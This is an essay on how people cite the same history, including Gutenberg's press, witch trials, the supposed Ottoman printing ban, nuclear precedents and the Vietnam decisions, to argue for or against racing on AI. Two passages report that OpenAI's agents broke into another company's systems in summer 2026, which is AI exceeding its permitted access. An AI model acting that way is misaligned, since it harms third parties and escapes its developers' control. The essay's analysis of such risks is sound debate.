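The historian Yuval Noah Harari disputes that the printing press led directly to science. In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, he points out that print spread a manual for hunting witches before it spread modern astronomy. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*, in 1487, and it sold for generations. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun, and the first few hundred copies didn't sell out. Harari argues that the press by itself was as useful to Kramer as to scientists, and he credits science to institutions that rewarded people for finding errors, such as scientific societies and their journals.

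Sociologists have since tested the connection. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt* (2024) asks why the trials happened then, when people had believed in witches for centuries. Its answer begins with a new theory that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy. Kramer and later writers set out this theory and told magistrates that the emergency justified torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention. Theologians had developed the theory before printing, but it had stayed within a small circle. By 1620 the *Malleus* alone had gone through 29 editions.

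The researchers collected data on 553 cities in Central Europe from 1400 to 1679, including when each held trials and where printers produced the manuals. They also accounted for climate, the strength of governments, religious competition and trade links. Cities tended to take up witch-hunting after the manuals appeared in print, and a trial in one city made trials nearby more likely.

This supports Harari, but it is weaker evidence of causation than Dittmar's. A printer might well have produced a manual where officials already wanted trials, and some trials came before the *Malleus*. The researchers see print as one of several causes, along with bad harvests, religious rivalry and weak control over local judges.

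Harari's order of events also needs a qualification, because printing spread useful knowledge before the scientific societies were founded. The *Treviso Arithmetic* came out nine years before the *Malleus*, and printers had produced hundreds of manuals for merchants by 1550. Printers sold books on both bookkeeping and demonology because people would buy them.

An accelerationist can accept all of this and reply that judges, not printers, tortured people. Some scholars argue that strong central governments suppressed witch trials and weak ones let them spread. If they are right, stricter rules of evidence would have saved more lives than limiting printing, and done less harm in other ways. A safety advocate can cite the same history as a reason to put such rules in place before the technology spreads.

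### Did the sultans ban it?

LeCun's evidence on refusal is weaker. Histories often repeat that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that Selim I did so again in 1515, but Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, concludes in the abstract of a 2017 article that the surviving sources do not support the idea of a ban. Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted the abstract in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023).

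Ann Blair (2023), Schwartz's teacher, retraces her search for the four bans historians had mentioned in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Schwartz found evidence that only two of the decrees existed, and neither banned anything. In 1588 Murad III protected European booksellers selling Arabic books in the empire. Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, reports that the decree named two Italian merchants, the Bandini brothers, and covered printed books in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian. In 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to print in Istanbul.

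Schwartz followed the footnotes back to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, who wrote that the two earlier sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death. Thevet offered no evidence and knew no Arabic. In the late 17th century Count Luigi Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, denied that any such ban existed. The story survived anyway; Europeans liked it as a sign of Eastern inferiority, and 19th-century Ottoman historians could use it to argue for limiting the power of religion. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* now calls the claims about 1485 and 1515 "unfounded".

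The delay was real, though. The Ottomans were quick to adopt new weapons but took almost three centuries to sanction printing in their own language. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans depended on religious authorities for their legitimacy and that printing threatened those authorities. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes an early European account in which the Turks believe that their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. There may also have been a ban whose text is lost.

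LeCun's explanation that calligraphers opposed printing is harder to defend, and his evidence for it is something a minister told him. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that calligraphers helped design the printed books, while religious scholars edited them and often ran the presses. When Müteferrika got permission to print, a religious ruling barred him from printing works on Islamic law and theology, but it also appointed three judges to check his books for mistakes. Most of Başaran's evidence is from the 18th and 19th centuries, so it can't show what scribes wanted in 1500.

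Printing in Arabic script was not entirely off limits before 1727 either. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s and a Christian press that operated in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. The receipts' printer may have been working for the government or for forgers.

The biggest problem for the argument is how little changed after the sultan permitted printing in 1727. In his decree, he listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, but for a long time they didn't. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. The earlier lack of permission was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

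LeCun could leave the ban out of his argument and say that societies without print missed out. Dittmar's results would support him, since 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500 and such cities tended to grow more slowly. But these cities lacked presses because too few people knew how to make type and printers who had found a profitable town had little reason to move on. The cities hadn't refused the technology, so the argument would give a reason to want it but no example of a regulator foolishly blocking it.

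### Taking the press "in a heartbeat"

Cowen, an economist, defends the printing press without using the Ottoman example. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he lists the writings of Lenin and Hitler and the Wars of Religion among the things it produced, but says that anyone redoing history would still take it "in a heartbeat".

Cowen's larger point is that nobody can foresee more than the short-term effects of AI, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would change. He thinks people who discuss the future at length become steadily gloomier because destruction is easier to describe than a coherent world. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, but he regards extinction as one distant possibility among many and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

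Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes one of Gutenberg's contemporaries who did make predictions. Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, complained to the Doge about printers in the early 1470s. He said that their cheap books were teaching young girls to sin and that writers like him were living like beasts in a stall. He was right that print threatened scribes' livelihoods, but he didn't foresee Luther or the *Malleus*, which supports Cowen's argument. It also undermines the use of silly old warnings as proof that new technologies are harmless, because printing did severe harm, though not the harm that people had worried about.

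The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what the aliens wanted. Listing a hundred things they might want wouldn't justify putting the danger at 1% either, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

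Alexander suggests that Cowen may be relying on a track record. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, and none of them killed humanity, so the risk from another should be close to zero. Alexander replies that human ancestors have produced a more intelligent successor species about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. By that count, the risk is close to 100%. His account of the biology is rough, and his own estimate of the risk was 33%. He wants Cowen to explain why AI belongs with the inventions rather than with the successor species.

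A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argued that although it may be impossible to foresee a technology's long-term effects, an engineer can still say that a certain design of nuclear power plant might melt down.

However, Alexander doesn't address part of Cowen's case. Cowen also thinks the long calm Americans are used to is ending with or without AI. He expects no international agreement, and he fears waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the safety problem. A reader could accept everything Alexander says about uncertainty and still favor going ahead with AI for those reasons. But they concern America and China in 2023 and don't depend on the printing press analogy. Cowen is also less agnostic than he advises others to be, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

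The choice also depends on who is making it. The people Cowen imagines replaying history are alive now and have inherited the science. A woman in a German town in 1620, with witch trials in the next town and an army on the way, might have chosen differently. Later economic revolutions raise the same problem. The Transformer essay mentions "Engels' Pause", roughly three decades before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh one generation's losses against another's gains, and neither LeCun nor Cowen proposes one.

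Any such sum also assumes that a later generation will be there to benefit. The wars and the trials ended, and the survivors' descendants had books. If AI killed everyone, or created a tyranny that nobody could remove, no later benefits would make up for it. LeCun finds such outcomes implausible, Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, and Alexander gave it a one-in-three chance. The history of printing can't help them settle this disagreement, because printing could not have caused human extinction.

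### Technologies that people survived

The Transformer essay instead uses the press to forecast that opponents of AI will lose. Its examples range from Plato's complaint about writing to the alarm over radio and smartphones. The main one is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. Most people were neither scribes nor skilled textile workers, and they liked cheap books and cheap cloth.

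The essay grants that AI threatens a larger group with far more political influence, including lawyers, doctors and writers, but still predicts that their opposition will fail. That prediction may be correct, but it doesn't show that the opponents are wrong about the technology. One reader replied that Plato was mistaken about writing but the critics of algorithmic social media were "essentially correct", and that a panic isn't unfounded just because it resembles an older one.

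The essay's examples are also a biased sample, because writers looking for inventions to compare with AI think of the ones still in common use. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and most uses of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, but few people remember these as great inventions that somebody once opposed. Leaving out such cases makes resistance look more hopeless than it otherwise would.

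The bias is total for extinction, because a society can look back over its inventions only if none of them killed everybody. On this reasoning, the survivors would find no extinction in their record whether their inventions had been safe or they had been lucky. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore 1, and Alexander's hundred harmless inventions are no evidence about the chance of extinction.

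The historical record is still useful evidence. If an invention had killed half of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it, and no such record exists. So LeCun is right that new technologies rarely do damage on that scale. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how similar AI is to earlier inventions.

It also depends on whether the danger grows with the power of the technology. If it does, a run of safe inventions is no more reassuring than the uneventful AI releases Roose mentioned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander compares such a record to a patient's safe doses of an experimental drug, which don't show that a larger dose is safe.

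### Whether AI is like a press at all

LeCun compares AI to the printing press because, in his view, large language models spread knowledge but do not generate it. He said so at VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans developed a similar idea more fully in *Science* in March 2025. They argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. A model condenses what many people have written so that others can use it. Writing and print also let people draw on what others had learned. They put markets and bureaucracies in the same category, because a price or an official statistic also compresses what millions of people know and do.

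If they are right, the analogy with print has the causal link it needs, but that doesn't mean everyone should hurry. Cultural technologies can upend a society, and the *Science* article focuses more on who benefits and how institutions adapt than on how fast anyone builds AI. In that respect, it is closer to Harari and the normal-technology view than to LeCun.

Harari disagrees with them about what AI is. A press could copy the *Malleus*, but it could not have written the book or decided which magistrates should get it. He considers AI the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. The reader who criticised the Transformer essay similarly argued that a scribe who lost his job to the press could still find work that required thinking, whereas AI competes for that work too.

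The cultural-technology account describes a chatbot that answers questions well, but it fits less well once a developer gives the model tools and a task and leaves it to work alone. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 without needing to persuade a reader first. LeCun himself made an exception for coding and mathematics at the United Nations, saying that models can "invent new things a little bit" in those fields. Even that is out of date, because AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

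Farrell and his colleagues could reply that people still build these agents, choose their tasks and give them access. That matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible, but the analogy is about how an idea turns into harm. Every witch trial needed a magistrate who believed what he had read in a manual or heard about the trials in the next town. Magistrates could also change their minds, and eventually they did, whereas an AI agent can act on a bad idea before anyone has a chance to reject it.

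LeCun expects other AI systems to provide the check. In the podcast he imagined a propaganda system built for Vladimir Putin, which would have to get past each voter's own assistant. That assistant would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam. This might work against propaganda, but a good rebuttal doesn't always persuade people quickly. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on the witch trials in 1563, and the worst decades of the trials came after it.

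## How one past event comes to support opposite conclusions

People disagree about these four events in different ways. The Ottoman ban that LeCun cites may never have existed, whereas Quiggin and Thomas agree about almost everything that happened on 1 January 2000 and still disagree about Y2K. Two people who cite the same history can differ in five ways: they may pick different episodes from it, believe different facts, disagree about what would have happened otherwise, match the past to AI differently, or weigh the same outcomes differently.

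### Which nuclear precedent?

An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis answered by calling for an international body to govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers. The interviewer was drawing on the history of the bomb and Hassabis on the inspections that came later, two parts of nuclear history that suggest different policies.

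People who compare AI to the atomic bomb tend to see it as a weapon or a possible catastrophe. In May 2023, leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts this statement with two proposals that drew on other parts of nuclear history. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman wanted something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

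The history of nuclear weapons alone offers several comparisons. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* uses the arms race to warn that unbridled competition will spread unsafe AI faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to comparisons with nuclear war because they encourage all-or-nothing thinking. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, in which the damage would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways.

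The arms treaties are the best precedent for an agreement between enemies. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states, including Sweden and Australia, might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others could follow as the cost fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate tacitly, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. For a safety advocate who wants Washington and Beijing to limit AI together, the treaty is a better example than Baruch's failed plan.

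Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the treaty's success would carry over to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where the core techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months.

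Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Their supply looks like a bottleneck because one Taiwanese company dominates production and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. However, AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Supporters of a treaty can reply that even a few months' delay is worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think early access to new models could give defenders time to prepare. But they would focus mostly on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage.

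The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to nuclear power, at least for accidents with non-military applications that nobody meant to be harmful. It notes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. Unsafe nuclear power caused local harm, and in many countries the backlash was strong enough to hold the industry back. The paper predicts that careless use of AI will also hurt a country's own people first, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering their safety standards. It therefore recommends ordinary regulation, sector by sector.

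This argument depends on the harm staying local, so it fits a self-driving car well but fits OpenAI's agents less well, since they broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan treat such escapes separately, as a risk of misalignment (AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions), and consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative.

Comparing AI to nuclear power doesn't settle how much regulation AI needs. Senator Graham admired the licensing of reactors, but according to *Radical Optionality*, techno-optimists see calls for early rules on AI as a repeat of the calls to over-regulate nuclear energy.

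The nuclear episodes need not conflict, because a reactor can be a sensible comparison for accidents and a treaty for capabilities that governments want to keep from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan state which risk their comparison covers. It is a mistake to derive a policy for all risks from an episode that suits one of them.

### Disagreeing about the same episode

People who cite the same episode may still believe different facts about it. For example, they may disagree about whether the Ottoman sultans banned printing. Historians are well placed to settle that question because they can look for the decrees.

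Quiggin and Thomas disagree about what would have happened on 1 January 2000 if nobody had repaired any computers. Better records could narrow their disagreement but not end it, because neither of them can observe that outcome.

The mapping can also differ when everyone accepts the same facts. In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, many Americans were comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked students in Los Angeles to accept that comparison and match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War. Of the 42 students whose answers they could use, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself in that war, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The other eight mixed the two versions.

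The students' choice of a match for America also affected their matches for other countries. Of those who matched America with itself and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain for Saudi Arabia. None of those who had matched America with Britain used Britain again for Saudi Arabia, and most of them chose France.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but emphasising different events. After a version that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students chose Roosevelt and America, and one chose Churchill and Britain. After a version that stressed Churchill and the British forces, two chose Roosevelt and America, and 11 chose Churchill and Britain. An accurate summary can therefore influence how readers assign the roles, and checking it for errors won't reveal this. The experiments didn't measure whether the way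 students assigned the roles changed their opinion of the Gulf War.

The Manhattan Project analogy can also support opposite conclusions, depending on which country people compare China to. Comparing it to Nazi Germany implies that the United States has nobody to negotiate with, while comparing it to the Soviet Union of 1944 leaves room for negotiation. When people argue about China's role, they can also end up assigning several other roles without defending them.

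Finally, people can agree on everything so far and disagree about values. Suppose two people accept Grace's history of Asilomar and agree that, given what scientists knew in 1974, the pause had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of preventing an epidemic. The pause was then a good decision if the epidemic would have been more than 1,000 times as bad as delaying some experiments by seven months. One person may care most about patients who would wait longer for a new drug, and the other about people who might die of a new disease. They can agree on how many people each outcome would affect and still disagree about how much worse the epidemic would be, and more research into 1974 wouldn't settle that disagreement.

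### Does citation by both sides make an analogy worthless?

A reader who has watched both camps cite the Manhattan Project might decide to ignore it. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Accelerationists cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to race to build AI, and safety advocates cite it as a reason not to.
2. A piece of evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial.
3. Therefore the Manhattan Project supports neither side.

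The second step holds for a single fact. Spies gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which bears on the claim that a country that wins a technological race can keep its lead. Suppose a leak like that has a 20% chance of happening if winners can generally keep their leads and an 80% chance if they can't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, for the claim and 4 for its denial. Whenever one ratio is below 1, the other must be above 1, so nobody can consistently count the leak in favour of both.

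The two camps tend to cite different parts of the Manhattan Project's history. Accelerationists usually cite how quickly a fully committed government got results. Safety advocates are more likely to cite what happened afterwards, including the loss of the secrets and the failure of international control. All of these things happened, and they bear on different premises of the argument for racing.

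That argument assumes that a concentrated effort would produce powerful AI much sooner and that the winner would keep its lead. Someone might start by giving each premise a 50% chance and think AI is enough like the bomb for the bomb's history to count as evidence. The numbers are again invented.

| Premise | Belief beforehand | Fact from the 1940s | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
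| A concentrated effort brings the technology much sooner | 50% | Only the country that committed itself fully had a bomb by 1945 | 4 | 80% |
| The winner can keep its lead | 50% | Spies gave Moscow a detailed description of the bomb | 1/4 | 20% |

If the two premises are independent, the chance that both are true falls from 25% (0.5 × 0.5) to 16% (0.8 × 0.2) after this person looks at the history. The Manhattan Project therefore counts somewhat against racing, although one of the facts supports a premise that racing needs.

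A different judgment about the spies would reverse the result. Someone who notes that they probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two might set the second ratio at 1/2. Belief in a lasting lead would then fall only to 33%, and the chance that both premises are true would rise slightly, to 27%.

Both versions of the argument against using the analogy fail because the first step is about a whole event and the second is about a single fact. Even where the history barely changed the verdict on racing, it was informative, because this person began with no idea which premise was weaker and now has good reason to worry about security.

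A person with one set of background beliefs can't conclude that all the facts, taken together, make racing both more and less attractive overall. If each camp claims that the whole event supports its position, at least one of them may be leaving out facts that hurt its case.

### What people already believed about AI

People can also disagree about what a single fact means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about who is playing which colour.

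Jern and his colleagues worked out when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the evidence, such as who is playing white, and they disagree about it.

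A study of nuclear power may be a real case of this. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Both groups became more confident in their original views about whether nuclear power was safe. The usual explanation is bias, but Jern and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different expectations. Supporters may have expected breakdowns in any plant and judged safety by whether engineers contained them, while opponents may have believed that a safe plant would hardly ever break down, so any breakdown was a bad sign.

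They claim only that the result doesn't prove the participants were irrational, not that it shows what the participants were thinking. Their simulations are a reason to use this explanation sparingly. Even in arrangements that allowed rational people's beliefs to diverge, the beliefs diverged in only about 5 to 12% of trials when the probabilities were chosen at random.

Two people can also keep disagreeing when they read the evidence the same way. Suppose one thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and the other thinks it is 90% likely. A fact that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves them to 31% and 97%. Both are now more confident in the claim, but the first still thinks it is probably false and the second is nearly certain it is true.

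When an accelerationist and a safety advocate accept the same facts about an event but reach opposite conclusions about AI, at least part of each conclusion must come from something other than those facts, such as their values or their existing beliefs about AI. Ng, for example, approved of the containment rules at Asilomar but opposed a pause in AI, mainly because he already thought that AI couldn't realistically escape. Someone could accept his whole account of Asilomar and still reject his conclusion about AI.

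The beliefs people bring to an analogy are often about technology in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts who disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society are often disagreeing about how history works. The paper sets aside whether the change would be good or bad. Some people expect technological progress to keep accelerating, which is an old idea. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how fast coal production was doubling. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

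Temperament may also play a part. Fisher and Severini mention that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who fears it could destroy humanity, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and described himself as "mildly depressed".

They probably understate how much of the disagreement, particularly about the next few years, experts can settle by testing AI systems. But Adams shows how much the choice of trend matters. Someone who expects acceleration will be less reassured by a century in which machines proved safe than someone who expects each invention to level off, even if both have read the same history.

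Different beliefs about AI don't always lead to different policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI but accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the West must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work. People who agree on a policy may therefore have drawn different lessons from the past.

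People can reasonably bring beliefs about AI to a historical comparison. Someone judging whether a lead in AI would last should consider how easily people can copy models, as well as what happened with the atomic bomb. But it is a mistake to present a conclusion as a lesson from history when most of it comes from a prior view of AI. A person can check for this by asking what they would conclude about AI if the event had gone the other way. If the answer is the same, the event contributed little to the argument.

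### Readings that can both be true

Some readings that people present as opposites are compatible. For example, a safety advocate says that the danger from the atomic bomb was real, and an accelerationist says that a rival would have built it anyway. The Soviet test of 1949 is consistent with both claims.

If a rival would have built the bomb and the danger was real, one country could not have removed that danger by stopping alone or by finishing first. Bohr's proposal to Roosevelt was an attempt to deal with both facts, and so is Amodei's plan for companies and then governments to slow down together. Both plans may be impractical, but a critic can't refute them just by repeating that somebody else will build the technology.

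The two main verdicts on Asilomar are also compatible. If Grace is right that the pause worked as planned but the danger hardly existed, it is evidence both that scientists can pause their research and that they may do so unnecessarily.

Other readings do contradict each other. Two people who disagree about whether most large payroll systems would have failed in January 2000 without repairs can't both be right. The familiar Y2K labels are less precise, so "disaster prevented" can be right about payroll while "false alarm" is right about power grids. Restating two readings as claims about the same systems at the same time helps show whether they conflict.

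Even a real contradiction matters only if it concerns a *crux*, a disputed premise that, if settled, would change at least one side's conclusion. The Ottoman ban probably isn't one, since LeCun could give up the example and keep his conclusion.

With the atomic bomb, by contrast, the two camps can agree that it was dangerous and that the Soviet Union would have built it, and still disagree about whether to race China. Their disagreement may depend on a present-day question, either whether China would keep to an agreement to slow down or whether American inspectors could tell if it didn't.

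## Whether people reason from analogies or choose them afterwards

Chris Wright stood outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos and compared AI with the atomic bomb. The history of the Manhattan Project may have persuaded him that America should race, or he may have already wanted a race and chosen the comparison because of where he was. His speech would have been the same in either case. But a better account of the 1940s could change his mind about AI if the history had persuaded him, whereas otherwise he would look for another example.

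Researchers have studied this question mostly by looking at decisions about war. Some think analogies shape judgement, so that a leader who remembered a different war would choose a different policy. Others think leaders reach their conclusions for other reasons, such as party, interest or temperament, and then look for a historical analogy to defend them.

### The Vietnam decisions of 1965

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, spoke against it, and three colleagues attacked his arguments. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out was more likely to start a third world war than going in. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked. He meant the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

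The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War* that officials used such comparisons to think as well as to justify what they had decided. He lists six tasks that an analogy can perform. It helps a leader define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response, and it suggests whether each option would succeed, whether it would be morally right and what dangers it would bring. Lodge's remark performed at least the first two tasks, by defining Vietnam as a case of Western weakness and putting the stakes at another world war.

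Khong interviewed Ball and many of the other officials, read recently declassified documents, and counted the comparisons officials made in public and in private. He then worked out which option each analogy favoured and compared that with what Johnson did.

Munich made withdrawal look disastrous, but it gave little guidance on how to fight. Ball preferred to compare Vietnam to Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, and this comparison favoured getting out. Korea offered more specific guidance than Munich. American troops had turned back a communist invasion there in 1950, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had entered that war when the Americans advanced towards its border, so it was also a reason to avoid provoking China again. Khong thinks this explains why Johnson sent ground troops but rejected the harsher forms of escalation.

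This is a much better argument than a collection of quotations would be. A general wish to contain communism could explain why Johnson stayed in Vietnam, but that wish was compatible with several ways of fighting. The Korean analogy accounts for both his intervention and his restraint. However, China had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, and a president might have shown the same restraint to avoid war with China, without thinking about Korea.

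The private records help because nobody in a closed meeting is trying to win over voters, though they may still be trying to win over each other. Lodge spoke after three colleagues had argued against Ball, when most of the room seems to have made up its mind, so his remark is about as likely whether he reasoned from the analogy or chose it afterwards. The interviews are weaker evidence than the documents because Khong spoke to Ball in July 1986, 21 years after the meeting, when everyone knew how the war had ended.

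Gavan Duffy later used the book to argue that explanations of foreign policy should give more weight to structure, roughly the circumstances that constrain leaders whatever they think. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, replied that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it tried to explain.

Some of Khong's shorter examples are more persuasive on this point because they show a leader changing course. The Truman administration had considered Korea unimportant to American security, but reversed that judgement when North Korea invaded the South. Khong attributes the reversal to Truman seeing the invasion as a repeat of what Hitler, Mussolini and Japan had done in the 1930s. Truman can't have been using the analogy to justify a conclusion he had not yet reached. But the invasion was also new information, and some of the reversal may have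 had nothing to do with the 1930s.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is harder to interpret. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the canal, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared him with Hitler. President Eisenhower did not accept the comparison. Britain had far more to lose at Suez than the United States did, which is consistent with the view that people choose analogies afterwards. But Eden had also recognised the danger of Hitler earlier than most politicians, and that experience may have made him too ready to see Nasser as another Hitler.

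### Reminders that should not matter

Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing which war people are reminded of. In the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), irrelevant cues to one war or another changed the policy that participants recommended. Participants did not choose the cues to defend an opinion, so the cues must have influenced the recommendations. This is good evidence that analogies can shape judgement, but it is less informative about how often they do so in politics, where people have parties, careers and earlier speeches to defend.

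Spellman and Holyoak, whose students matched the Gulf War with the Second World War, suggest why irrelevant details have this influence. Superficial resemblances mostly affect which past case comes to mind. Once people have a case in front of them, they are fairly good at ignoring such resemblances and comparing causes. On this account, visiting Los Alamos might well make an energy secretary think of the Manhattan Project, and he could still reason sensibly about it afterwards. He would be less likely to think of the electrical grid, even if that analogy fits well.

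In public debate, someone else usually supplies the historical case, and listeners often know little about it. Of the 122 students in the first Gulf War survey, 15 didn't match Iraq with Germany, even though they had just been told to treat Saddam Hussein as Hitler. People who know so little about a case have to rely on the version of history they are given.

Even so, there were limits to how far a slanted history could change the analogies students drew. Spellman and Holyoak wrote four accounts for their second experiment, two of which were meant to separate a leader from his country. One stressed Churchill's personal role but America's role as a nation, and the other stressed Roosevelt but played down America. Of the 22 students who read these versions and gave usable answers, 19 still kept leader and country together, matching President Bush with Churchill only if they also matched the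 United States with Britain.

The researchers then tried the same thing with invented planets, where students could not rely on history they had learned at school. Students had to match a large country, led by a humane president, to one of two others. When a kind king ruled the large country and a cruel dictator the small one, all 24 students with usable answers matched the president with the king and his country with the king's. When the king ruled the small country and the dictator the large one, 9 out of 22 matched the president with the king but his country with the dictator's. So people can match a leader with one ruler and his country with another ruler's if they have enough reason to, but familiar history makes this harder.

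An analogy chosen only as decoration can still influence the speaker's later reasoning. Someone may compare China with Nazi Germany simply to make a speech about AI sound urgent. If a summit is then announced, the comparison implies that those who attend are like Neville Chamberlain. That may affect what the speaker thinks of the summit, even though he hadn't considered one when he chose the analogy.

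Spellman and Holyoak also claim, based on published reports about Western leaders, that it would be no great exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy". Their experiments can't support this, since the first began after the fighting had started. Their own description of the debate also casts some doubt on it. Hawks talked about Hitler and doves about Vietnam, as we would expect if each side had chosen a past war to suit the position it already held.

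### Politics and the unknowable past

The best evidence that people choose analogies afterwards comes from research on experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists what they thought of counterfactuals about the Soviet Union, including whether Soviet communism would have turned out milder if the party had removed Stalin early on. Liberals found this easier to believe than conservatives did. Such claims can't be tested, and the experts' politics were a good guide to which ones they would accept.

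Tetlock also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the Soviet archives. The experts tended to accept the research when the imagined discovery supported their views, and found more to criticise in the methods when it contradicted them.

These results matter for the AI debate because much of it depends on counterfactuals like whether Stalin would have let inspectors in or how many unrepaired computers would have failed. They don't quite show that politics came first, because a specialist might have become a conservative partly by studying Stalin. The archive test is stronger evidence that it did, because in it experts were judging methods, and whether a method is sound shouldn't depend on which side its results help.

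### Two histories of Vietnam in 2009

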